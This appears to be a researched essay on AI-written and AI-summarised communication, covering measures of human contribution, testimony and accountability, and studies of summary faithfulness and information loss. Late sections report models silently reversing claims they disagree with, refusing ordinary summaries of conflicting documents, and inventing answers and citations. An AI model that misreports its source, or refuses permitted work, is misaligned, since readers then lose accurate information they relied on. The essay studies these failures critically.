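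Researchers have tried to measure how much of a text comes from its prompt. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start with how improbable a model finds the text y when it has seen no prompt, which they write as I(y). They then calculate how improbable it finds the same text after seeing the person's input x, written I(y | x). The human share is

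φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

If a text scores 900 bits without the prompt and 630 with it, the prompt accounts for 30%. Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models polish the full text, or write a new one from only a summary, a title or, except for the poems, a subject. The human share fell in that order, as it should. Human annotators also judged which text in each of 1,500 pairs had the larger human contribution. They agreed with the measure in about 96% of cases, but the sample contained only pairs to which the measure had given very different human shares.

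A low share suggests that the prompt would give a reader nearly everything the sender put in. The news articles in the data average 533 words and their titles average nine, so a model working from a title has to supply most of the article. When the model has only polished a draft, the prompt is that draft, and the reader gains little by asking for it. But the formula counts only what the person typed. If the person chose one of twenty drafts, the formula would count that choice as the model's contribution. It also can't distinguish a fact the model looked up from one it invented.

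The advice to send the prompt also assumes that the prompt is short. Laurie Voss's rule of thumb, quoted in Willison (2025), is that models are good at turning a lot of text into less, so-so at producing about the same amount, and hopeless at producing more than you gave them. Bob's business case falls into the last group. But some people dictate a long ramble and have a model condense it. The ramble contains at least as much of their meaning as the condensed version, and perhaps more of their character, but a busy colleague would probably still prefer the condensed version.

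### An interview instead of a prompt

A proposal called LAAC, short for "LLM as a Communicator", keeps a model between sender and recipient but has it write no long document. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, describe the round trip as "communication theater" and would replace it with six steps:

1. The sender starts a conversation with an interviewing model.
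2. The interviewer asks questions suited to the kind of message, such as deadlines and action items for a business email, or methods and results for a research paper. It should ask about anything unclear instead of filling the gap itself.
3. Another model turns the transcript into a structured record of claims, the evidence for them and how certain they are.
4. The sender reads the record and corrects it.
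5. Recipients put questions to a third model.
6. That model answers only from the record, and should say so when the record has no answer.

The interview is the most promising part. If the building manager's prompt doesn't mention the wing, later processing can't recover it, but an interviewer can ask which wing. The sender can also supply the missing fact when making corrections in step 4. After that the inequality applies again, so the record and the answers can at best preserve what the sender has said.

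Rafi and colleagues built a version for academic papers, with Claude in all three roles, in which reviewers question the record instead of reading a manuscript. In their test procedure, an expert plays the author of an existing paper, and they compare the resulting record with the original. For five published computer-science papers, they judged the record 85–90% accurate on abstracts and main contributions but only 60–70% accurate on detailed methods and statistics. For example, an author's "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy", when a reviewer needs the exact figure.

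They also ran one interview transcript through the extraction step ten times, varying the model's randomness. A limitation the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten records. The low-randomness settings gave more consistent records but sometimes missed nuances.

The last stage consisted of 50 questions. When the record contained the answer, the model answered correctly 82% of the time. When it didn't, the model invented a plausible answer 31% of the time, and it rarely expressed doubt. It sometimes made up page numbers or authors' names for the papers it cited. An invented answer is especially damaging here because the recipient has no finished document to check it against.

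This is thin evidence. Rafi and colleagues call the findings preliminary and acknowledge that they tested one design on a small sample. Some of the 50 questions required inference, and the paper doesn't say how many were of each type. If the types were equally common, the 31% amounts to about five invented answers. Newer models may do better. A more important limitation for choosing between LAAC and the prompt is that no group of recipients got just the sender's notes, so the tests can't show whether the interview is worth the sender's time.

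Rafi and colleagues recommend linking every item in the record to the interview statement behind it, so that recipients can check the source. These links would help readers of a long paper, but a tenant who follows one from a memo about the water ends up reading what the manager typed.

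## The case that someone must stand behind a text

People who want AI to do the reading and people who would rather see the prompt mostly agree that a text's value lies in its contents. They disagree about the easiest way to get at them. Others think a text also matters as something a person has done. When a neighbour writes "the bridge is safe", the reader gets a claim about the bridge and a person who has committed to it, and may need that person's commitment more than the claim itself.

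TsviBT made this argument in 2025, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. It has four steps:

1. When people share words, they care mainly about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, a model's text has no such thinking behind it.
3. So the text cannot do the job in communication that a person's text does.
4. So nobody should share it as if someone had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

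Two people can publish the same words and give readers different reason to rely on them, depending on how each reached the claim. This answers an obvious objection to the first step, that the thinking behind a text can't matter because readers see only the text. Suppose two neighbours both send the message "the bridge is safe". One inspected the bridge that morning, and the other assumed it was safe after seeing a lorry cross the day before. A driver has much better reason to rely on the first neighbour's message.

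TsviBT holds that a speaker who asserts something also promises that they use the words roughly as the listener does, consider the point relevant, believe it, and came to believe it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs. The speaker also promises to keep thinking about it if the listener wants to pursue it. People need these promises because they can't easily check most of what they hear, such as expert opinions, personal stories and reports of what somebody felt.

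### Reputation, questions and sources

Someone who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it. Other people keep a rough record of who turned out to be right, often by subject, so they may trust one friend about mathematics and another about grief. They make allowances for a remark that began "this is just a guess". But the record is useless if speakers can withdraw claims from it afterwards. Someone who was wrong can admit the mistake, but if they presented a text as a serious view and later say it was only AI text, TsviBT compares that to falsifying accounts.

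Listeners also want to question the author. They may ask for an example, which possibilities the author rejected, or what the author is least sure of. TsviBT would even rather have a clumsy, literally wrong text from a person who was struggling to say something true, because questions might bring it out. A model can explain a term in the text, but it can only guess at what the author rejected unless somebody recorded it.

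Finally, listeners trace a claim to whoever first made it. In TsviBT's example, David is deciding whether to ostracise Alice. Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve. For illustration, suppose David initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice is dishonest, and that any accuser is four times as likely to accuse a dishonest person as an honest one. Two independent accusations would raise the chance to 80%. If both come from Eve, David has only one accusation, and the chance is 50%.

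This kind of mistake is easy to make with text from a model, because the text often repeats what people generally say without attributing it to anyone. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training should preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source or the reasons to doubt that source. A model that searches the web and links to its sources partly solves the problem, if the links eventually lead to someone who was in a position to know.

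### Whether the argument needs the model to be mindless

The second step drew the most criticism. TsviBT had written that no mind behind the text investigates anything or corrects itself. One commenter answered that OpenAI's GPT-5, given a hard enough task, writes code, fixes its own errors and looks up what it doesn't know. TsviBT replied that the claim was about the kind of investigation that creates interesting new concepts. TsviBT thought models might well have whatever mental states grammar and simple facts require, but lack the deeper ones that produce such concepts. This reply has become harder to defend as models have taken on longer and more original research.

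The conclusion can hold even if models have minds. A popular comment under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* pointed out that their text would still not be *your* testimony. The LessWrong moderator who announced the site's new rules, which build on that essay, took the same view in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, arguing that it is enough that someone else produced the text. Plagiarism is bad partly because it misleads readers about what the plagiarist believes, as well as stealing credit. Another commenter thought nearly the same complaint would apply to a human ghostwriter who expands a rough draft, but ghostwriters were always too expensive for this to become a general problem.

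Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by asking who can be held responsible. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave hasn't understood the claim well enough to assert it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, it cannot testify. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that other agents be able to sanction whoever makes an assertion, and they think language models fail this test even after training for correctness. On either account, making a model cleverer would not be enough to meet the requirement. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* instead defends the idea that AI can testify, and rejects the intermediate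 category of "quasi-testimony" as unnecessary.

Sparrow and Flenady claim that a machine's statements, taken by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe anything. That sounds too strong, since people learn things from thermometers. They answer with Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Someone who knows the parrot's record can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the person draws the conclusion and has to answer for it. So a model's output can be good evidence, but somebody still has to vouch for the model. Usually a designer, manufacturer or regulator has already done so without the user noticing.

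### What an AI reader cannot supply

Suppose a woman buying a house receives a ten-page survey that a model drafted from a template and a few photographs. It says "The cellar shows no sign of damp", but the surveyor never went into the cellar and didn't read the draft. The buyer's model summarises the survey accurately, including the claim about the cellar, but she paid for someone to inspect the house, and nobody inspected the cellar. She can't discover this by asking her model more questions about the survey, so she needs to phone the surveyor. An AI reader could help by listing the claims that depend on someone having been in the room.

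A milder version of the problem arises when the surveyor did write the report. If the surveyor wrote "no visible damp on the day" and the summary reads "the cellar is dry", the surveyor has not committed to the second claim. The buyer can ask for the original wording where money depends on it, which is easier if the summary quotes and attributes the important claims.

People can also vouch for a summary. One commenter on TsviBT's essay gave the example of someone who posts a model's summary with a note saying they have reviewed it closely and think the model did a great job. Such a note is testimony. A solicitor who had read the whole survey could write one for the buyer, but would be vouching only that the summary matches the survey.

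### Proof of thought and mental proof

Readers can also learn something from the effort behind a text, but effort is separate from commitment. A plumber who texts "valve's gone" will answer for a message that took three seconds to write, while nobody will answer for an anonymous fifty-page pamphlet that may have taken months.

Martsinovich says that text once carried proof of thought, and objects to passing on AI output because the sender's good name gives it a fake proof. Martsinovich would allow it if the sender has thought the text through and adopted it, or if the recipient has agreed to receive it. Opening a message with "I asked ChatGPT and this is what it said" meets neither condition, but offering to share the log of a useful chat with anyone who wants it meets the second.

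Disclosing that a text is AI-written doesn't always satisfy the reader. In *If You are Asking for Human Attention, Demonstrate Human Effort*, Bedor describes proposing a software design and receiving an AI-written critique from a teammate, who warned that it might contain mistakes because they hadn't read it. This satisfied TsviBT's rule, since the teammate hadn't passed the critique off as their own. Bedor was still annoyed, and wondered why the critique deserved more of Bedor's time than the teammate had given it. When sending AI text to colleagues, Bedor now labels it and adds personal comments.

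*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains why readers cared about effort. A *mental proof* is an observable action that certifies something others can't see in a person's mind, such as what the person knows, values or intends. People need such proofs when someone could gain by lying and neither reputation nor law keeps that person honest.

The first is costly signalling. Let b be what a person gains from an action and c what it costs them. The action separates sincere people (S) from insincere ones (I) when

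b_S − c_S > 0 > b_I − c_I

The action is worth taking only for sincere people, so anyone who sees a person take it can infer that the person is sincere. Sincere and insincere people may differ in what they give up by taking the action or in what they gain from it.

Suppose passing a difficult mathematics course is worth 8 to any student, and the effort required, measured on the same scale, is 2 for a strong student and 10 for a weak one. Only strong students enrol, so a pass shows ability. If a model does the work and students need almost no effort, everyone enrols and a pass no longer shows ability. If AI only halves the effort, to 1 and 5, weak students gain 3 by passing, so they enrol too. The course would still separate the two groups if passing were worth less than 5. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the general point that a signal can still work when thinking takes less effort, as long as some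 difference in effort remains, but it can support only smaller rewards.

The other way is proof of knowledge, an idea from cryptography. A good protocol lets someone who has the knowledge always convince the examiner, and gives someone who lacks it almost no chance. Exams and job interviews are informal versions. Language models break the second condition, because people without the knowledge can now use them to produce the answer. Wojtowicz and DeDeo quote the 1985 paper that introduced these protocols on the advantage of a live exchange over a written proof, whose writer has to answer every possible question in advance. This supports TsviBT's wish to ask follow-up questions, but mainly in conversation, because an author questioned by email could paste the questions into a model.

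Their main worked case is the apology. Say a man has told a friend's secret at a party. According to the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare, whom they cite, he should identify who wronged whom, acknowledge in detail what happened, recognise the harm, and affirm that he broke a social norm. He can't do this well without understanding how the evening looked to his friend, so a good apology is a proof of knowledge. It also takes effort. Suppose the effort counts as 6, and repairing the friendship is worth 10 to a man who values it but only 4 to one who wants to avoid an awkward month. The first gains 4 by apologising properly and the second would lose 2, so only the first apologises. If a model cuts the effort to 0.5, both apologise, and the friend can't tell from the apology which man values the friendship.

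An apology has to show both that the writer understands the offence and that he has put thought into the apology. Using a model may damage the first less than the second, because the model wasn't at the party and the man still has to tell it what he did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had used AI heavily. Using it for spelling and grammar had neither effect, as the theory would predict, since correcting a spelling mistake saves the writer hardly any thought about the friend.

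On this theory, people with no other way to earn trust lose the most. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a student in a country without a working system of qualifications, who could once have won a professor's attention with a thoughtful email. The professor now has no reason to be impressed by one, while a student from a well-known university can still point to the university. This complicates midtermist12's argument that AI writing helps outsiders, because it may improve each outsider's email while making all such emails less convincing. Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow that some signalling is wasteful and that people may be better off without it. Where signalling is worth keeping, they want a clear way to tell assisted messages from unassisted ones.

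### Text that people read for information

Several commenters on TsviBT's essay said that they usually read to learn about the world. One of them cares much more about whether a text is accurate than about whether a humanlike mind produced it, but still wants to be told when a model wrote it. That priority is surely right for a great deal of reading. TsviBT would have to reply that readers often can't judge accuracy themselves and then rely on whoever is telling them.

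Another commenter imagined two posts at opposite ends of this range. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Anyone could verify the number, so it would be just as valuable if a model had found it. The same is true of a proof that a computer has checked. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model made them up, the collection is worthless, even if no reader could tell.

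*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) would turn the first case into a rule that an AI system may assert or deny something only if it can present grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". The rule would help with claims that have checkable grounds, but it would do little for the veterans, whose accounts matter because they were there.

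Most posts mix the two kinds of content. The commenter's real example was a popular LessWrong post that Buck had produced with Claude and then edited substantially. It argued a general case but also mentioned Buck's unsupervised time online as a teenager and how optimistic many of Buck's acquaintances were. Readers couldn't know whether Claude had invented these remarks. Buck then published the original draft, which contained both remarks word for word and so showed that Claude hadn't invented them.

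TsviBT also argues that nobody has a good reason to post a model's text. If it contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to share it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is no reason to post it. The argument is weak where it assumes that anyone who has investigated a claim could write something better. As one commenter objected, writing readable prose is a separate skill, and some of these people lack it.

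### Endorsing a text instead of writing it

Such a person could let a model write, check the result and put their name to it. Butlin and Viebahn consider this possibility as proxy assertion, in which an AI system generates the words on a human's behalf. TsviBT partly concedes the point, saying that the more the poster changes the text, the less the objection applies. Careful checking also counts, provided the poster would have changed anything they found wrong.

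When LessWrong announced its rules, one author proposed this standard for himself, saying he would stand by a piece as fully as if he had written every word. A moderator replied that this was roughly the real standard, but that people had proved surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. New users were worst at this, but established users also misjudged too often. The announcement suggests that this happens because a model asked to edit a draft may swap words and add qualifiers that change the meaning, in a style that readers tend to skim. The author may then approve the draft and discover that they aren't confident about a sentence only when somebody asks why it sounds so certain.

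One user objected that the rules would spoil a long series of posts, already two-thirds written, that Claude had cleaned up from dictation. The user had noticed nothing wrong with the posts, but on rereading them found them basically useless and began rewriting everything by hand. Claude was mostly not to blame, because the dictation had left out explanations that other readers would need. The posts had seemed finished to the user, who already understood the material.

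These reports deserve some weight because the moderators read a great many such posts, but they are impressions from a skewed sample. Moderators are most likely to notice AI text when it reads badly, so they may overlook authors who have good reason to endorse a model's words.

Checking properly also takes time. In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a discussion among developers of the Swift programming language, one participant said that people who post AI text should rigorously review all of it for accuracy and repetition, and that if they did, the model would probably never save them time. That seems too pessimistic for somebody who writes slowly in a second language, but it suggests that much of the time people save comes from skipping the check.

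Courts have long held lawyers responsible for the contents of filings they sign. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a sworn declaration on the dangers of AI and deepfakes that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, drafted with a model's help. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist. The judge excluded his testimony and reminded the lawyers who had filed it that their responsibility for accuracy was "personal, nondelegable". In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for one company had broken the same rule by signing filings with fabricated authorities. It sanctioned four of them according to their part in the violations and released the fifth from further sanctions.

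Because a person had signed, these courts had somebody to punish, and they could not have punished a model, but the signature did not mean that anyone had read the cases. Even people who do check a text can miss errors. In a court filing quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, the firm Latham & Watkins explained that its team had clicked the link in an expert's footnote, reviewed the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but had not noticed that the title and authors were wrong.

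Sparrow and Flenady worry about the opposite injustice, in which people have to answer for output that they never vouched for or could not verify. They would let each community decide who may vouch for a machine, based on qualifications and a record of sound judgment, and withdraw that permission if it turns out badly. They don't think this closes the gap, which they describe as "only plastered over".

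All this may seem to apply just as well to careless people. One commenter thought TsviBT should simply have told readers not to cite dubious sources without checking them, and considered recent models more reliable than most humans. A moderator agreed that purely human writing often fails LessWrong's standard too, but thought AI writing was much worse. The first commenter has a point, because a person who posts unread AI text under their own name can lose their reputation like anyone else. But they can now post more before readers learn to ignore them.

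Some writers treat text differently when it expresses their own views. Willison (2026) writes anything that contains an opinion or the word "I" himself. He lets models draft documentation for his software, but removes lines such as a claim that a design makes the code easier to maintain, because the model has made up the reason.

Other readers don't accept endorsement at all. Culbreth's *Can editing create* describes a post from the Rust programming language team. Its author had started from a model's draft, reworked it heavily and taken responsibility for the result. When readers found out about the model, some were loudly upset. Other members of the project called for a retraction, and the author agreed.

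## How much survives when a model summarises

Since a faithful summary can still leave out what its reader needed, researchers measure unsupported statements and omissions separately.

### Measuring unsupported statements and omissions

The usual automatic check for unsupported statements takes a summary one sentence at a time. A model trained for the purpose receives the source and one sentence of the summary. It estimates the probability that the source *entails* the sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must accept the sentence too. It also estimates the probability that the source contradicts the sentence, and that the source leaves the matter open. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, applied this check to summaries of clinical trials. If a summary has n sentences and pᵢ is the entailment probability of sentence i, its faithfulness score is

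F = (number of sentences with pᵢ > 0.5) / n

Suppose a clinic writes to its patients, "We expect to move to Mill Road in May if the council approves the lease. Until then, collect prescriptions from the pharmacy next door." A model summarises this in three sentences: the clinic hopes to move to Mill Road, the move will take place in May, and the new building has free parking. A good checker might give these probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.01. Only the first passes, so F is one third. The sentence about May fails because it leaves out the condition that the council must approve the lease. The sentence about parking fails because the letter doesn't mention parking, and it would fail even if the building had free parking. *HALoGEN* (2025), a set of tests for invented content, likewise counts an unsupported statement in a summary as a hallucination even when it is true.

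Omissions don't lower F. If the model had written only that the clinic hopes to move, F would be 1, but a patient still wouldn't know where to collect a prescription. Human annotators often score summaries the same way. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) instructs its annotators to treat a sentence as consistent with the source even if it omits some or all of the specific details.

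To measure omissions, researchers list the facts that a summary ought to contain and count how many of them a reader could recover from it:

C = (listed facts that the summary conveys) / (all listed facts)

C depends on what the person drawing up the list thinks matters. A patient who takes tablets every day would put the pharmacy at the top, while a neighbour worried about traffic would leave it off.

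Experts can also judge omissions directly. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists deducted points for missing concepts, incomplete statements and missing references, and scored correctness separately. Expert-written summaries did slightly better overall than the models' summaries, though not in every category, and Claude Sonnet's came close. Reviewers correctly identified the expert's summary in 32 of 50 attempts. One reviewer who identified it thought GPT-4o's summary was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

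### How often current models make mistakes

The AI company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries introduce unsupported content. Each model summarises the same private set of articles, and a detector scores every summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a company blog post, lists the May 2026 rates as 10.4% of summaries for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

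Vectara chose articles that would be hard for the best models, so the rate for everyday email is probably lower. The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a replacement, a model judge that is given examples of errors labelled by people. It agrees with human judgments notably better than earlier automatic checks do. The rates are also getting old. The ranking lacked several models already on sale in May, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the models of late 2026.

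One summary in ten sounds much worse than the 1.47% that Williams cites from a study of clinical summaries. But clinicians in that study checked 12,999 individual sentences, while Vectara counts whole summaries. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a ten-sentence summary contains at least one such sentence is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

The two rates are similar, although they come from different texts and models. The clinicians classed 44% of the unsupported sentences as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

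Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries, and instructed them to use only the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1, a clear violation, to 3, fully faithful. The summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, 2.29 for getting the numbers right and 2.71 for reporting good and bad results evenly. Because one person scored so few summaries, these averages are a better guide to which faults are common than to how common they are. Giving the models related research papers as background raised the mean entailment probability by only 0.0125.

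People still write better summaries than models when they take care. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. Raters who didn't know the source of each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The human summaries scored higher for information and faithfulness, while those from GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. This difference may explain why earlier studies, which only asked people which summary they preferred, often found models as good as people or better. The study didn't compare model summaries with reading, skimming or ignoring the documents, which are the alternatives for a manager who has forty unread emails and nobody to summarise them.

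Checking a summary sentence by sentence misses some subtle distortions. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models overstated some research results and described others so vaguely that they misrepresented the evidence. *Attention Flows* (2026) found that model summaries of novels place their emphasis differently from Wikipedia summaries. Every sentence in a summary could pass the check even if half the summary covered a minor finding.

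### A news article after a hundred relays

The most detailed study of what gets lost is *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026). It adapts the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave the output and the same instruction to a fresh copy of the model, which had not seen the original. Each chain had 100 of these relays, and they ran 100 chains for each text. At the end of each chain, they used one more call to ask the model to share the information with a human reader.

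The first text was an invented news article of 195 words about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 remained, or 34%. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, and the count then settled at around nine. Rewriting the text for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

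| Details in the article | Share left after 100 relays | Relays until half had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% | more than 100 |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | about half or more | more than 100 |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25–50% | 7–57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1–3 |
| Hedges, and claims made by the people quoted | under 25% | 1 |

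Most email exchanges involve only one or two steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara give no overall count for those, but in the last row of the table, half of the hedges and claims were gone after a single relay. In the article, a councilman who voted against the project argued that its budget was likely to increase. Someone who read even the first summary instead of the article could therefore miss that the budget was in dispute.

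Counting surviving details can also miss errors. The article mentioned that a parks project in 2019 had gone 40% over budget. The relayed version that Ghafouri and Ferrara later showed to human readers kept the 40% figure but wrongly gave it as the possible overrun of the library project. The same version gave January 2024 as the starting date, although the article hadn't specified a year for the start.

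Much of the loss came from shortening. The article shrank from 195 words to about 50, about a quarter of its length, and the final texts kept a third of the marked details. A person writing a 50-word version would also have to drop many details, but the study had no human summaries for comparison.

### Certainty, disagreement and emotion

In four further experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara sent other kinds of text through the same chain. One used ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the link described as anything from speculative to a mathematical fact. The originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 relays all ten had settled near 4.4. Cautious versions had become more assertive and extreme ones less so, which left readers with little way to tell how confident the original author had been.

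Disagreement was also often lost. A text on data privacy described three points of view and the drawbacks of each approach. The final texts retained, on average, fewer than one of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. The relayed versions tended to list factors to balance instead of describing people who disagreed.

Another experiment used two texts that each contained four arguments, one about allowing apartment buildings in residential areas and one about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The final texts kept 25% of the key phrases from the arguments that people usually find persuasive and 14% of those from weaker arguments. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally. An argument's strength made little difference when it was the only one in a text, so the weaker arguments lost more mainly because they appeared alongside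 stronger ones. One final version about the speaker names all four considerations as parts of a "four-pillar framework" but gives no reason for any of them.

The last experiment followed social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. Strong feelings faded over 100 relays. A model judge still classed only 4% of the disgusted posts as disgusted, though anger, anxiety and joy remained recognisable in about 90% of chains or more. After the relays, 96% of the anxious posts were still classed as anxious. A final call, which rewrote each text for a human, cut that to 27%, and most of the rest now read as hopeful. This result is the most relevant to ordinary use, since an email assistant also makes a single call and writes for a person.

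### What people took from the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each kind of text to read either original or relayed versions. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed one. The relayed version omitted the answers to two questions, the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected, and almost none of its readers got those right. They scored 78% and 88% on the other two. They learned less mainly because the text contained less information, and they partly noticed this, since they were less likely to feel that they had enough information.

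The finding that relayed text seems more credible comes from the paragraphs on sweeteners. On a seven-point scale, relaying raised credibility by 0.90 for a boastful original and by 0.64 for a cautious one. The first increase is reasonable, because the original called weight loss an irrefutable fact, while the relayed version said only that people use sweeteners to eat fewer calories. The increase for the cautious text is more worrying, because its "scattered observations" had become "recent research" even though there was no new research.

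Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relayed text looks more authoritative but informs people less. The evidence for each effect comes from different texts, and no single group of readers showed both. Relaying made a worse impression with other texts. Readers rated the relayed text about the speaker much less fair to both sides than the original (4.46 out of 7, against 6.46), though their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. Readers also found the relayed Seattle posts less genuine. One plain announcement of a new job had become a search for housing near a light-rail line, which its author had never mentioned.

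### How much depends on the instruction

These experiments used one model, and a hundred relays is far more than any email goes through. The instruction matters at least as much, because it told Gemini to pass on only what was important without specifying what that was.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, instead had each model in a chain reissue a complete brief containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and quantities. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six relays in all five message formats. When the prompt also required names and numbers to stay word for word, no facts were lost. A much smaller model kept only 61% to 82%. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) attributes the high fidelity of an earlier chain of 15 agents to an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

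Someone who depends on summaries can use this by asking the model to keep every date, amount and condition. But a complete restatement of a long report would also be long, so a reader who wants to save time has to accept some omissions.

Summaries also keep more when each is written from the original rather than from the previous summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the players had to discover. Eight AI agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. They learned less than one agent that played eight rounds and remembered them all. Agents that received the complete record did as well as that single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could consult the full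 record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. For one model, the share of a game's rules stated in the notes rose from 24% to 47%.

Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to revise the note they had inherited, made little difference. The percentages won't carry over to email, because working out the rules of a game is harder than copying facts from a message. But an assistant that follows a long email thread should probably still reread the messages whenever it updates its summary, rather than add the newest message to the previous summary.

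### When a model disagrees with the source

A summary can also depart from its source because the model corrects what the source says. Suppose a supplier writes that its new disinfectant makes hand-washing unnecessary, and a hospital's purchasing manager asks for a summary. If the model writes that the supplier recommends the disinfectant alongside hand-washing, the summary is wrong, even though the advice is better, because the manager needed to know that this supplier makes dangerous claims.

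Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presented as the findings of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and conflicted with it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The measure is the difference between the two rates:

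FaithGap = FaithRate(agreeing) − FaithRate(conflicting)

Every model Zahraei and colleagues tested wrote faithful summaries more often when it agreed with the claim than when it didn't, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with about 99% of its summaries faithful when it agreed and 66.7% when it didn't. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family. Most of the gap appeared during a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and teach it to prefer one. During that stage, the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points. They suggest that the preferred answers teach models to avoid repeating harmful claims, even when repeating them is the task. Prompts intended to prevent the problem didn't solve it.

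The gap also includes refusals. On conflicting documents about subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%, while Tulu-3 silently reversed it in 46.9%. The manager would notice a refusal and read the supplier's letter herself, but a reversed claim would give her no reason to check.

Most office email contains nothing that would provoke this. When asked directly for a summary on political, historical and other subjects where the models had no firm belief, every model's summaries were faithful at least 86.6% of the time. The tests used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and various open models rather than the leading models of late 2026, so the current size of the problem is unknown.

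### Errors that a faithful summary passes on

The opposite problem arises when the source is wrong and the summary repeats the error. A faithfulness check can't catch this because it compares the summary only with the source. In the previous section's example, a summary that repeated the survey's false claim of a dry cellar would get a perfect score and still mislead the buyer.

Zeng shows that such errors can persist. Halfway through some of the six-relay chains, a program replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with another plausible name. Three relays later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in chains that the program had left alone. The false name did not detectably affect the other facts, so nothing around it looked odd. These chains used the small model, but a stronger one could hardly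 have done better, because no other fact in the brief indicated who the right person was.

Some errors can be spotted from the text alone, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. A model that quietly fixes the total makes the summary more accurate but less faithful, and the reader never learns that the sender made a mistake. It would be better for the model to report the figure as written and add a separate note that it looks wrong. Zahraei and colleagues count such a note as faithful, and the reader can then ask the sender about the figure.

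### Summaries of text that a model wrote

Almost all of this research varies who wrote the summary or what the source claims. For someone receiving AI-written email, the question is whether a summary loses more or less when a model wrote the source. Hardly any studies seem to test this directly by comparing summaries of human-written and model-written sources.

The relay chains only hint at how well models preserve model-written text. From the second relay on, Gemini received only text it had written itself, and little more disappeared after the first 20 relays. This could be because models preserve such text well, or equally because there was little left to remove.

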